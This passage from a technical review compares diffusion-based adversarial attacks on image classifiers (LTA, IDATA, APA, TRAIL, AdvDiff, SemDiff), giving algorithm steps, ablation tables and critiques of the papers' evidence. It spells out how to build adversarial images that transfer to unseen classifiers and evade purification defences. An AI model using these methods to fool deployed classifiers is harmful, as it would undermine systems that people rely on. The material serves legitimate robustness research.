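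An attacker can also use only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, without the denoising network. *Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) did this soon after DiffAttack appeared. The attack encodes a photograph into the clean latent z_0. It then decodes z_0, classifies the result, and moves z_0 in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats these last three steps 30 times and sets no limit on the distance from the original.

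Zheng tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With the convolutional network ConvNeXt as the surrogate, it reduced the average accuracy of three other classifiers to about 40%, compared with 53% for the pixel attack PGD. But with ViT-B as the surrogate, the latent attack transferred slightly worse than FGSM, a single-step pixel attack, though still better than PGD.

Zheng objects to DiffAttack because he thinks the denoising steps change what a picture shows. His example is a photograph in which DiffAttack altered a vegetable beyond recognition and removed a watermark from the background. But this photograph had gone through the whole attack, so the change to the latent could have caused the damage. Denoising the same photograph without an attack would have shown whether denoising alone causes such changes.

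Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, developed the idea further. Their attack, LTA, takes a photograph, its label and a surrogate classifier, and looks for the latent z that minimizes

−(average cross-entropy over random transformations of D(z)) + 10 · (average excess over the pixel limit)

The excess for one colour value is how far its change exceeds 16/255, or zero if it doesn't. LTA makes 150 updates with the Adam optimizer. At each update it resizes and crops the decoded picture in four random ways, because the autoencoder works at 256 pixels and most classifiers take 224. A change that works with only one method of resizing might fail on another classifier. Every 10 updates, LTA also smooths the accumulated change with a small Gaussian blur to suppress local artifacts.

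The pixel limit is soft, enforced only by a penalty, because the decoder is nonlinear. Clipping the pixels and re-encoding the picture would disturb the latent, and no simple limit on the latent corresponds to a limit on the pixels. The penalty is also weak. If every colour value exceeded the limit by 0.02, the penalty would be only 0.2, far less than the attacker can gain in cross-entropy.

LTA's images break the limit. An image whose colour values all stay within 16/255 of the original has a PSNR of at least 24.05, but LTA's images average 22.26 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues varied the limit from 4/255 to 32/255, and the average success rate changed by less than half a point.

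Their ablation contains the most direct evidence on whether an attack needs denoising. The success rates below are averages across the classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Version | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.118 | 34.6 |
| Optimized latent | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.369 | 122.1 |
| Optimized latent, random transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 | 0.387 | 129.9 |
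| Optimized latent, smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.204 | 85.0 |
| Optimized latent, transformations and smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 | 0.237 | 97.7 |
| Full LTA, with the soft pixel limit | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.235 | 96.9 |

The reconstruction baseline in the first row shows that the autoencoder causes few of the errors. Optimizing the latent without any denoising raises the success rate to 96.8%. Random transformations add only 1.3 points to this plain version, although Shaar and colleagues call them the main driver of transfer. After smoothing, they add 8.3 points. Smoothing greatly improves the images but lowers the success rate by almost 15 points when used alone.

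LTA is a much stronger attack than DiffAttack on the same photographs, but its changes are much easier to see. Excluding ResNet-50, LTA's average success rate is 88.7%, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack and 81.3% for P2FA, a recent pixel attack. DiffAttack has an LPIPS of 0.124 and an FID of 49.0, both about half of LTA's. In a small study, eight people judged whether single pictures were original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean photographs original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.0% of LTA's, and 19.2% and 11.5% of those from two pixel attacks. These answers don't show whether people would still label the altered pictures correctly.

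Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's transfer to the decoder, which turns changes in the latent into smooth, large-scale changes in the picture. LTA's changes do contain less fine detail than those of the pixel attacks, but this analysis covers only the full attack, whose periodic smoothing would also suppress fine detail. The version without smoothing transfers even better, so measuring the spectrum of its changes would be a better test of the explanation.

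### Invertible diffusion and coarse changes

IDATA returns to denoising and makes it cheaper to differentiate. It adapts EDICT, a sampler that Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, designed for editing photographs. EDICT avoids the approximation in DDIM inversion by keeping two copies of the latent, x and y, and updating them in turn. With a and b as the coefficients of an ordinary DDIM step, one denoising step begins:

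x' = a · x_t + b · ε_θ(y_t)

y' = a · y_t + b · ε_θ(x')

To recover x_t and y_t from x' and y', the attacker runs the network on x' and solves the second equation for y_t. The attacker then runs the network on y_t and solves the first equation for x_t.

The one-number example from the section on inversion had a = 1.061 and b = −0.158. Suppose both copies start at 1.017 and the network predicts 0.55 there. Then x' is 0.992. If the network predicts 0.54 at 0.992, y' is 0.993. In the reverse step, the network receives 0.992 and again predicts 0.54, which gives y_t = 1.017. It then receives 1.017 and again predicts 0.55, which gives x_t = 1.017. Both copies return exactly to their starting value even though the two predictions differ.

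The copies would slowly drift apart, so each step also mixes them, giving each copy's own value a weight of p = 0.93. Mixing shrinks the gap between them to p², or about 86%, of its previous size. Inversion has to stretch the gap by the same factor, which over 50 steps magnifies any rounding error in the gap about 1,400 times. Wallace and colleagues therefore compute in double precision.

"EDICT: Exact Diffusion Inversion via Coupled Transformations" measured reconstruction error on 5,000 captioned photographs with 50 steps. The mean squared error was 0.015 for EDICT, the same as for the autoencoder alone. DDIM inversion gave 0.030 without a prompt and 0.420 with full prompt guidance in both directions. Using 200 steps reduced the DDIM error to 0.023 without a prompt but raised it to 0.497 with full guidance. However, EDICT runs the network twice as often as DDIM inversion.

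IDATA uses invertibility mainly to save memory. It stores only the final pair of latents, not the network's intermediate results for all 20 denoising steps. For each step in the backward pass, it reconstructs the pair of latents that the step started from, recomputes the step's intermediate results, uses them to compute the gradient and then discards them. Peak memory therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps.

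An attacker could save most of this memory without an invertible sampler. Checkpointing, the recomputation described earlier, works with any sampler and stores only each step's input. For a 224-pixel image, 20 pairs of latents take up about half a megabyte. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) had already used EDICT to optimize latents for image generation. According to *DITTO* (2024), a paper on generating music, the published code for that method uses checkpointing rather than the sampler's invertibility, which would need two more network passes per step.

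The attack itself runs as follows:

1. Encode the photograph, duplicate the latent, and invert the pair through 20 of 50 steps.
2. Split the pair into a coarse part and a fine part with a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each block of 2 by 2 numbers with one scaled average and three differences.
3. Add the change δ to the averages only, and recombine the two parts.
4. Denoise and decode both copies. Compute the surrogate's loss for both pictures, plus twice their LPIPS distance from the original.
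5. Update δ with momentum and return to step 3, for 20 iterations in all. The first copy becomes the adversarial image.

A change of 0.02 in one average adds 0.01 to all four numbers in its block, so the attack can't create a pattern finer than a block. It also adjusts a quarter as many numbers.

EDICT guarantees exact reconstruction only if inversion and denoising use the same predictions. IDATA inverts at a guidance scale of 0, which uses predictions without the prompt, and denoises at 1, which uses predictions with the prompt, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The memory saving is unaffected, because the backward pass retraces the denoising steps using the same prompted predictions.

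The ablation separates the two components:

| Sampler | Part of the latent changed | Average success rate | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Ordinary | Coarse only | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Invertible | All | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Invertible | Coarse only | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The invertible sampler cuts memory use by about two thirds and barely affects the images or their success rate. Restricting the change to the coarse part makes the images more similar to the originals but lowers the success rate by 2 to 3 points. This contradicts the claim in *IDATA* that the restriction improves transfer, unless the claim is about images of equal quality, which the ablation doesn't test.

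In the paper's main comparison, IDATA has the highest average success rate for each of the four surrogates, usually by a narrow margin. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reaches 62.7% on the other classifiers, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack at almost the same LPIPS. IDATA's lead is larger against purification. When Mixer-B is both surrogate and target, the DiffPure defence lowers IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points and the other attacks' rates by at least 12.4 points.

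### Whether the denoising steps are needed

An attack can fool classifiers without denoising, including classifiers it had no access to. LTA's ablation shows this, because the success rate rises from 10.2% to 96.8% between two versions that both skip denoising. None of the other three papers tests an attack without denoising. Pei and colleagues come closest, with only one or two steps, and their attack still transfers, though the autoencoder may help.

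Denoising may still help an attack stay inconspicuous. In HAM's ablation, replacing the prompt lowered the FID by almost 7 points, which shows that how the denoising steps are run affects image quality, but not that running them is better than skipping them. In IDATA's test of depth, attacks on shallower latents transferred less well, and inverting 24 steps instead of 20 raised the LPIPS above the chosen maximum of 0.14. Inverting more steps therefore made the attack stronger but the image less similar to the original, as running more updates does in LTA.

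LTA and DiffAttack differ in too many ways to tell whether denoising explains DiffAttack's seemingly better image quality. LTA makes five times as many updates at ten times the learning rate, and has no loss that protects the layout. Even its mildest published settings leave the LPIPS at about 0.2, so nobody knows how well it would transfer at DiffAttack's 0.124. The DiffAttack paper's test without a diffusion model doesn't isolate the effect of denoising either, because it changes pixels instead of the autoencoder's latent. A direct test would run one attack with the same losses after 0, 1, 5 and 20 inverted steps, adjust each version to the same LPIPS, and compare how well the images transfer and whether people still recognize what they show.

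## Fitting the diffusion model to the image first

Most of the attacks so far change only the latent and keep the diffusion model's weights fixed. APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment) and TRAIL, both from 2025, also change the weights, separately for each photograph. APA trains the model to reproduce the photograph before the attack begins, so that the image stays more coherent when the latent changes. TRAIL trains the model to produce adversarial versions of the photograph.

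### Two aims in one loss

ACA optimizes for both misclassification and resemblance with a single objective, the cross-entropy minus a penalty on squared distance from the photograph. Suppose that raising one number in the latent increases the cross-entropy at a rate of 3 and the penalty at a rate of 2. The combined gradient is 1. On the first iteration ACA uses only the gradient's sign, so it raises the number by the full step of 0.04, as it would with no penalty. If the attacker doubles the penalty's weight, the combined gradient becomes −1 and ACA lowers the number by 0.04 instead. Other optimizers can take steps between these two, but the two terms still conflict wherever the changes that fool the classifier also alter the picture.

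In SCA, Pan and colleagues avoided the conflict by dropping the penalty. DiffAttack kept its extra losses. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, attributes DiffAttack's lower success on other classifiers to the priority it gives imperceptibility.

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced APA to separate the two aims. They warn of reward hacking, in which an optimizer raises its score by an unwanted shortcut, in this case fooling the classifier by spoiling the picture. The latent makes this easy, because even a small change to it can visibly alter the picture.

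TRAIL starts from a different problem, which is that Stable Diffusion learned to produce natural images and may rarely produce ones that fool many classifiers. An attacker who changes only the latent would then have to push the model toward images it is unlikely to produce.

### APA's fitting stage

APA fits the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W is 320 by 320, it holds 102,400 numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 320 by 8 and A is 8 by 320, so training adjusts only 5,120 numbers. Jiang and colleagues chose LoRA because training the whole network on one image is inefficient, can degrade image quality and may erase what it learned in earlier training.

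*When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a paper on hiding backdoors in image generators, gives 4 to 16 as the typical rank and compares the limit on rank to a low-pass filter. LoRA learns broad, smooth changes easily but has trouble learning very different responses to similar prompts. If the same holds for latents, the limit suits APA, which needs nearby latents to produce similar pictures.

The fitting stage solves:

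maximize −E‖ε − ε_{θ+Δθ}(z_t, t, C)‖² over Δθ

Here Δθ is the set of added LoRA weights, and E is an average over random noise ε and random steps t. Apart from the minus sign, this is the loss the diffusion model was originally trained with, applied to one image instead of millions.

Jiang and colleagues call it a visual-similarity reward. They begin with the similarity between the photograph and the finished picture, which would take a full denoising run to compute, and replace it with a sum over single steps. The noising formula shows the connection:

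ẑ_0 − z_0 = √((1 − a_t) / a_t) · (ε − ε_θ)

A better noise prediction therefore gives a better estimate of the photograph. But the prediction error is multiplied by a factor that is 1 when a_t = 0.5 and about 14.5 at z_T, so an error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by 0.1 when a_t = 0.5 and by about 1.45 at z_T. The reward weights the prediction error equally in both cases, so it gives less weight than a direct measure of similarity would to the noisiest steps, which determine the layout.

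A perfectly fitted model would defeat the attack, because it would return the photograph from any latent and changing z_T would have no effect. Partial fitting weakens the effect of z_T. For a one-number latent whose possible clean values have a standard deviation of 1, a change in z_T reaches the output at about full size. If fitting narrows the standard deviation to 0.25, a change of 0.1 in z_T moves the output by only about 0.025. Fitting therefore makes the attack more stable, but the attacker needs larger changes in z_T to move the output by the same amount.

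### APA's attack stage

With the LoRA weights in place, APA inverts the photograph to a latent z_T⁰ and solves:

maximize L_ce(F(x_adv), y) over z_T, subject to: ‖z_T − z_T⁰‖∞ ≤ 0.4

The objective has no term for resemblance, which now depends on the fitted weights and the limit. APA makes 10 updates of 0.04 with the same momentum as ACA, so no number can move by more than 0.4 and the limit never takes effect. ACA's limit is 0.1. If every number in APA's latent moved by 0.4, the change would be 40% as long as the noise, and the altered latent would be noticeably longer than ordinary noise.

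The classifier's loss on the finished picture provides what Jiang and colleagues call trajectory-level feedback. They argue that this is too coarse on its own, because each denoising step affects the picture differently. APA therefore also consults the surrogate during each of the last 10 denoising steps:

1. Compute the model's estimate ẑ_0 of the clean latent from the current z_t.
2. Blend it with the photograph's own latent: z_in = √(1 − a_t) · z_0 + (1 − √(1 − a_t)) · ẑ_0.
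3. Decode z_in, classify it, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z_t. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values and add it to a running total m.
4. Subtract √(1 − a_t) · sign(m) from the predicted noise, and take the denoising step with the result.

The blend makes the picture clean enough for the classifier. The photograph's latent gets 90% of the weight when a_t = 0.19, where the estimate is poor, and 30% when a_t = 0.91.

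In the earlier example of a step from a_t = 0.8 to 0.9, the fourth instruction shifts the predicted noise by 0.447. The sampler multiplies this by 0.158, so each number in the latent moves by 0.071 in the direction that should raise the loss. The limit of 0.4 applies only to z_T, not to these later moves.

To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, APA averages the finished picture with the decoded estimate from each of those steps and applies random padding, resizing and brightness changes. It then updates z_T using the average loss over all these versions. Jiang and colleagues call this diffusion augmentation.

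The attack has two main versions. APA-SG uses ACA's skip gradient with 50 denoising steps. APA-GC uses checkpointing to compute the gradient through the denoising chain, with only 10 steps to save time. A variant, APA-GC-P, changes the prompt's embedding instead of the latent.

### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack stage with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

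| What the attack changes | Step-level feedback | Augmentation | Gradient | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on nine other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | No | No | Skip | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Latent | Yes | No | Skip | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| Latent | No | Yes | Skip | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Skip | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Checkpointing | 99.7% | 88.0% |
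| Prompt embedding | Yes | Yes | Checkpointing | 99.5% | 62.1% |

Step-level feedback alone raises transfer success by 6.6 points and augmentation alone raises it by 14.1, but together they raise it by 27.0. Augmentation alone lowers success on the surrogate and raises it on other models, as expected if it reduces overfitting. Checkpointing adds another 12.7 points, which Jiang and colleagues credit to the more precise gradient. But the number of steps also falls from 50 to 10, and they found that APA-GC did worse with more than 10, so part of the gain may come from the shorter chain.

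The simplest version of APA, in the first row, resembles ACA with a fitted model. It reaches 48.3%, while ACA reaches 59.5% on the same nine classifiers, even though APA's latent can move four times as far. This fits the expectation that a fitted model responds less to changes in its latent. The gap doesn't measure the effect of fitting exactly, because ACA also tunes the empty-prompt embeddings. But APA's advantage in transfer evidently comes from its attack stage.

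Fitting should help mainly by preserving the content of the pictures. When the fitted model regenerates the photographs with no attack, the results have an SSIM of 0.85, and the classifiers' average error rate rises from 6.83% to 7.60%, or about 8 extra errors per 1,000 images. ACA's reconstructions cause about 5, so fitting isn't needed to keep the label of an unattacked picture. Jiang and colleagues show sample pictures in which the fitted model keeps the content after random or adversarial changes to z_T, while the unfitted model loses it.

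### Resemblance at equal attack strength

To check whether fitting improves resemblance only by weakening the attack, Jiang and colleagues built a one-stage version of APA-SG. It skips the fitting and subtracts λ‖z_0 − z̄_0‖ from the attack's reward, where z̄_0 is the latent at the end of denoising. As they raised λ, SSIM improved and the success rate fell. They call this reward hacking, but any two competing aims would produce the same pattern. The two-stage attack combined success and SSIM better than the one-stage version, which is the more useful finding. Fitting still doesn't remove the trade-off. When they applied step-level feedback over more denoising steps, the attack became stronger and the images worse.

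Their comparison with other attacks, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, includes DiffPGD-MI, which adds noise to the pixels and then passes the picture through a diffusion model:

| Attack | Average success on nine other classifiers | LPIPS | SSIM | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPGD-MI | 57.5% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| APA-GC-P | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
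| APA-SG | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| APA-GC | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

APA-GC-P is almost as strong an attack as ACA, and its LPIPS is about a quarter of ACA's. APA-SG and APA-GC beat ACA on both success and resemblance. The gain in resemblance over ACA therefore doesn't come from weaker attacks. Over four surrogates, transfer success is on average 12.5 points higher for APA-SG than for ACA and 24.4 points higher for APA-GC, although APA-SG does worse than ACA against the classifier Swin-B with three of the four surrogates.

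The result for prompts is surprising because attacks that changed the prompt embedding transferred poorly in the DiffAttack paper's experiment. APA's step-level feedback and augmentation may explain the difference. A changed prompt could also change the image too much and make the generator draw a robin, but the fitted weights probably help prevent this by tying the output to one particular goldfinch.

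Jiang and colleagues don't compare APA with DiffAttack, which keeps images much closer to the originals than ACA does. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* tests all three attacks on eleven classifiers, averaging each classifier's accuracy over attacks that use the other models as surrogates. The average accuracy is 39.4% under DiffAttack, 38.6% under ACA, 28.0% under APA-SG and 17.7% under APA-GC. The FID is 65.4 for DiffAttack, 64.8 for ACA and 72.0 for APA-GC, so APA-GC is a much stronger attack, but its images are less natural by that measure.

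These experiments do not compare APA and DiffAttack at matched strength. Comparing LPIPS values across papers would not be reliable, because the values for ACA alone range from 0.37 in the APA paper to more than 0.7 in the HAM paper.

### The cost per photograph

Each fitting update needs only one noise prediction and one backward pass through the network. If a photograph took 200 updates, for example, the fitting would require 200 forward and 200 backward passes. APA-GC's 10 attack iterations of 10 steps require about 200 forward passes, including those that checkpointing repeats, and 100 backward passes, not counting the step-level feedback. The fitting would therefore take at least as much computation as this part of the attack.

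An attacker has to repeat the fitting for every new photograph, but not for every new surrogate classifier, because the fitting doesn't use one. The code repository *APA*, by deep-kaixun, has a separate script for each stage, so reusing the fitted weights should be simple.

### TRAIL: fitting the model to both aims

TRAIL (Transferable Robust Adversarial Images via Latent Diffusion) uses what it calls test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model to the single image being attacked. During the attack, it updates the denoising network's weights using a loss that combines an adversarial term, which favors misclassification, with a perceptual term, which keeps the image realistic. The adapted model then generates the adversarial image by repeatedly adding and removing noise, with the same two objectives guiding the denoising.

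This keeps both aims in one loss, which APA was designed to avoid. It may work better on weights than on a latent because a network has far more numbers to adjust. The model could learn, for instance, to draw this goldfinch in the same pose but with a feather texture that misleads the surrogate. Having more numbers to adjust also makes it easier to overfit to that surrogate, and the attacker can't reuse the weights for another surrogate as readily as in APA.

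TRAIL argues that adapting the model moves its distribution closer to that of ideal adversarial images, and that this improves transfer. Better transfer alone wouldn't confirm this explanation, because guided sampling and repeated noising could also contribute. Running the same sampling with the original weights, and comparing transfer at the same resemblance to the photograph, would isolate the effect of the adaptation.

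### Whether a fitted model still keeps the picture natural

Unrestricted attacks rely on the generator to keep their images natural, and fitting changes the generator. A probabilistic formulation by Zhang and colleagues, which *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* describes, helps to show what happens. It treats an adversarial image x' as a random draw from:

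p_adv(x') ∝ exp(−c · L(x', y_tar)) · exp(−d(x, x'))

Here y_tar is a wrong label, L is the classifier's loss for that label, d is the distance from the photograph x, and c sets the attack's strength. The logarithm is −c · L − d plus a constant, which is the usual weighted sum with its sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues replace the distance factor with a diffusion model that reconstructs x. Fooling the classifier still competes with staying close to x, but the diffusion model's probabilities now determine which images count as close.

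A general diffusion model gives high probability to any natural picture, but after tight fitting it favours near copies of the photograph. This narrower standard of naturalness is enough as long as the result stays near the photograph. If a strong attack pushes the result further away, its naturalness depends on how much of the original model survives. Much of it should survive in APA, which keeps the original weights frozen under the LoRA update. In TRAIL, the adversarial loss changes the weights themselves, so naturalness depends more on the perceptual part of the loss.

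*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) tested Zhang and colleagues' method under the name ProbAttack. In a user study of similarity to the original image, ProbAttack scored 0.80, compared with 0.76 for DiffAttack and 0.28 for ACA. It also beat both on four automatic measures of image quality, but scored below the clean photographs on all four. A diffusion model fitted to one image can therefore produce good images, though these comparisons don't control for attack strength.

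Jiang and colleagues answer the question for APA with NIMA scores. The clean photographs score 4.99, the fitted model's reconstructions 5.13 and APA-GC's images 5.39. They also observe that APA's changes are subtle and mostly in the background. But APA-GC has a worse FID than DiffAttack and ACA in the eleven-classifier test. The two measures can give conflicting results because NIMA rates each image's appeal, while FID compares whole collections of images.

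## Starting from random noise instead of a real image

An attacker who has no suitable photograph, or who wants new pictures, can let the generator supply the content as well as the attack. A basic version works like this:

1. Draw the initial noise z_T at random and choose a class, such as "goldfinch".
2. Denoise z_T into a picture, with the class as the prompt.
3. Classify the picture, and stop if the label is wrong.
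4. Otherwise change z_T in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and return to step 2.

Song and colleagues made adversarial images from random noise with a GAN in 2018. With a diffusion model, the attacker can also change the latents during step 2. Either way, there is no real image to invert, so the attack has no reconstruction error and doesn't need null-text optimization.

### What the photograph provided

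A small change to a labeled test photograph probably leaves the label correct. But a picture generated from the prompt "goldfinch" may not show a goldfinch, and a search for classifier errors tends to select the pictures that don't. Suppose the generator draws a robin in 2% of its goldfinch pictures, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the rest. Among 1,000 pictures, there are 20 robins, which the classifier labels correctly, and about 10 misclassified goldfinches. The attacker counts 30 successes, but 20 of them are generator errors. Optimization can increase that share, because drawing a robin is one way to raise the loss for "goldfinch".

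*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) calls such pictures flipped-label examples and points out that the attack success rate can't be used to detect them. A picture can also fail to show anything recognizable. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao et al., 2023) generated women's faces that a gender classifier labels as male and compared them with faces from the GAN attack. Some of the GAN's pictures aren't coherent faces, but a success rate based only on the classifier's output would still count them as successes.

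LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR need a reference image. Since there is no original here, the attacker can use the picture that the same noise produces without an attack as the reference. This comparison isolates the attack's effect, much as a reconstruction baseline does, but it doesn't test whether the unattacked picture showed a goldfinch. FID needs no matching original, but it also doesn't test whether pictures match their labels.

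Random noise can produce an unlimited number of pictures, which also makes success easier. If 5% of unattacked pictures fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A fair test would therefore allow as many attempts with unattacked pictures as with the attack. The main success table in the AdvDiff paper has no row for unattacked pictures.

### Keeping the noise on its shell

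Stable Diffusion's initial noise for a 512-pixel image consists of 16,384 standard normal numbers and has a length of about 128, as in the calculation for ACA's limit. The length hardly varies from draw to draw. The square of each number has a variance of 2, so the squared length has a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,384) = 181, and the length has a standard deviation of about 181 / (2 × 128) = 0.71. About 99.7% of draws therefore have a length between 125.9 and 130.1, which places them in a thin shell around the surface of a sphere of radius 128.

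The diffusion model learned to denoise arrays with lengths close to 128, but the classifier's gradient doesn't keep the optimizer near that length. A change of length 64 at right angles to the noise increases the total length to √(128² + 64²) ≈ 143, about 21 standard deviations above the typical length. The network may then fail to remove all the noise. At the first denoising step, the sampler multiplies any remaining noise by about 14.6 when it estimates the clean latent.

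One remedy is to rescale the noise after every update, in this case by 128/143 = 0.89. The optimizer can then move any distance along the shell. An attack on an inverted latent normally also has to stay near its starting point. ACA's limit, for example, allows a turn of only about 6 degrees.

Another is to add a penalty on unlikely lengths. The obvious penalty is the negative logarithm of the normal density, which is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, but it has its minimum at zero. The density is highest there, yet the region around zero is so small that random draws never land in it. The penalty should use the distribution of the length r instead:

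r²/2 − 16,383 · ln r

The negative log-likelihood of the noise's length r is lowest at r ≈ 128, which is the typical length of 16,384-dimensional Gaussian noise. If the optimizer shrinks the noise by 10%, to a length of 115.2, this penalty rises by about 170. The more obvious penalty, the negative log-density of the noise vector itself, falls by about 1,556, so minimizing it pushes the noise away from its typical length.

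A random search can stay on the shell by mixing the current noise with a fresh draw, using suitable weights. Two random draws are almost perpendicular, so weighting each by 0.5 shrinks the mixture's length to about 90, while weighting each by 0.707 keeps it near 128.

However, an array with the right length may not look like noise. An array in which every number is 1 has a length of exactly 128 but no randomness. HAM's realignment also fixes only the length, so it has the same limitation. A constraint on the output can catch some of what these checks miss. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) uses one in a defence that optimizes the latents of a related kind of generator, aligning the generated samples with the distribution of clean data to keep the latents valid.

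### AdvDiff's update of the initial noise

AdvDiff uses a diffusion model that takes a class label instead of a text prompt. On ImageNet it works as follows:

1. Draw z_T at random, and choose the class to draw and the wrong label y_a that the classifier should give.
2. Denoise over 200 DDIM steps, using the classifier's gradient to steer the latents.
3. Classify the result, and save it if the label is y_a.
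4. Update the initial noise and return to step 2, for 5 rounds in all.

The update in step 4 is

z_T ← z_T + k · ∇ log p(y_a | z_0)

where p is the classifier's probability for the wrong label, the gradient is with respect to the clean result z_0, and k sets the strength. Dai and colleagues use k = 0.5 on ImageNet.

They derive the formula from Bayes' theorem. To draw noise that is more likely to lead to the wrong label, they multiply the normal density of z_T by a factor that grows with p. If the logarithm of that factor is linear in z_T with slope g, the product is another normal density with the same variance σ² and its mean shifted by σ²g. At z_T the variance is almost 1, so the shift is approximately the gradient times the chosen strength.

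The weak step in AdvDiff's derivation is the linear approximation, which Dai and colleagues obtain from a Taylor expansion around z_0. The expansion is reliable only if z_T is close to z_0, but z_T is nearly pure noise and lies roughly 128 or more away. There is no reason to expect the classifier's gradient for a finished goldfinch picture to remain accurate at that distance. In practice the update makes the same approximation as ACA's skip gradient, but ACA at least normalizes its gradient and limits the total change. AdvDiff adds the gradient at full size and has no constraint on length, so the noise stays near the shell only if k and the number of rounds are small.

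In the experiments, more rounds fooled the classifier more often but lowered image quality, which Dai and colleagues attribute to a disturbed noise distribution. At k = 10, some pictures were visibly noisy. The researchers recommend few rounds because steering during denoising already succeeds most of the time. AdvDiff's high success rates are therefore mainly evidence for steering and give little indication of how well the noise update works alone.

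### Steering the sampler and blending in a photograph

Alotaibi and Ahmed's taxonomy separates attacks that perturb a latent from attacks that steer the sampler, but AdvDiff does both. After each steered denoising step, it moves the latent slightly along the classifier's gradient for the wrong label, in proportion to the noise variance at that step. AdvDiffuser instead runs a small pixel attack on the still noisy image after every denoising step, with an L2 limit below that step's noise level so that later denoising can remove conspicuous changes. Both methods get poor gradients in the early steps because the classifier was trained on clean images, not noisy ones.

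AdvDiffuser can work entirely from random noise. Against the gender classifier, which had been through adversarial training, it succeeded on 99.1% of faces with an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for the GAN attack. It can also take in a photograph without inverting it:

1. Use Grad-CAM to compute a mask m, with values near 1 where the object is and near 0 in the background.
2. At each denoising step, add noise to the photograph at the level that belongs to that step.
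3. Combine the two: m × (noised photograph) + (1 − m) × (attacked picture).

If the mask is exactly 1 over the goldfinch, the bird in the final picture comes straight from the photograph and the generator supplies only the background. The label then depends on the photograph again. The DiffAttack paper tested the opposite mask, which protected the background and let the object change.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines this blending with AdvDiff's steering and noise update. It computes the mask with ScoreCAM, which measures how much the classifier's score rises when only certain regions remain visible. In its ablation, ScoreCAM gave a higher success rate on ResNet-50 than Grad-CAM (97.6% against 92.6%) and a better FID (44.9 against 56.8).

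ScoreAdv runs the noise update for 3 rounds, and Huang and Tang also warn that too many rounds distort the noise. They found that the strength of this update matters less than the strength of the steering. One likely reason is that ScoreAdv's sampler adds fresh noise at each of its 1,000 steps. The same z_T therefore leads to a different picture in the next round, so a gradient computed from the last picture may not suit the new one. Their formula for the update replaces z_T with a newly noised version of the last picture, although their algorithm keeps the old z_T. Using the newly noised version would return the noise to the shell but discard most of what earlier rounds had changed.

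*DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) treats the photograph as an optional condition. It samples from an approximate posterior that combines the diffusion model's prior over natural images with an adversarial constraint and a reconstruction constraint. The reconstruction constraint adapts the method to different kinds of attack, and an attacker without a photograph could presumably leave it out.

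### SemDiff: changing attributes instead of noise

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) find in *SemDiff* that images from AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser have visible, meaningless local patterns. They attribute these patterns to the intermediate latents in which the attacks work. Random noise dominates these latents, so no simple direction in them corresponds to a change such as thicker eyebrows. The classifier also gives useful gradients only in the late steps, when the layout is already settled, so the attacks can change little except fine detail.

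SemDiff works on the deepest feature maps of the denoising network, where the grid is coarsest and the features carry more meaning. It first learns directions in these features, each corresponding to an attribute relevant to the classifier's task, such as bushy eyebrows or a strong jawline for a gender classifier. The attack then generates a face from random noise and optimizes the weights of all the attributes together. A positive weight strengthens an attribute, and a negative one produces the opposite change.

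A penalty keeps the weights small. Suppose the label flips when the weights of equally effective attributes add up to 3, and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Using one attribute gives a penalty of 3² = 9, while using three attributes with a weight of 1 each gives a penalty of 3. The penalty therefore favors several slight changes over one large one, which is what Dai and colleagues want, because a single attribute usually has to change too much before the classifier errs. SemDiff leaves the initial noise as drawn, so it stays on its shell, though large weights could still push the features out of their normal range.

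ACA changes the initial noise z_T and can remove a person from a scene, so such changes aren't limited to fine detail. The main difficulty is controlling them, because the attacker can't easily tell in advance what a given change will do to the picture. The objection to noise therefore applies better to steering the image than to all changes of z_T.

SemDiff improves control but leaves more doubt about an image's true label. People also use eyebrows and jawlines to judge whether a face is a man's or a woman's, so an attack that alters both on a woman's face may bring people closer to changing their answer too. The SemDiff paper reports that its attack succeeds more often and makes less perceptible changes than earlier attacks on human faces, animal faces and ImageNet pictures, but a natural-looking face can still have an ambiguous label.

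### Inverted and random starts compared

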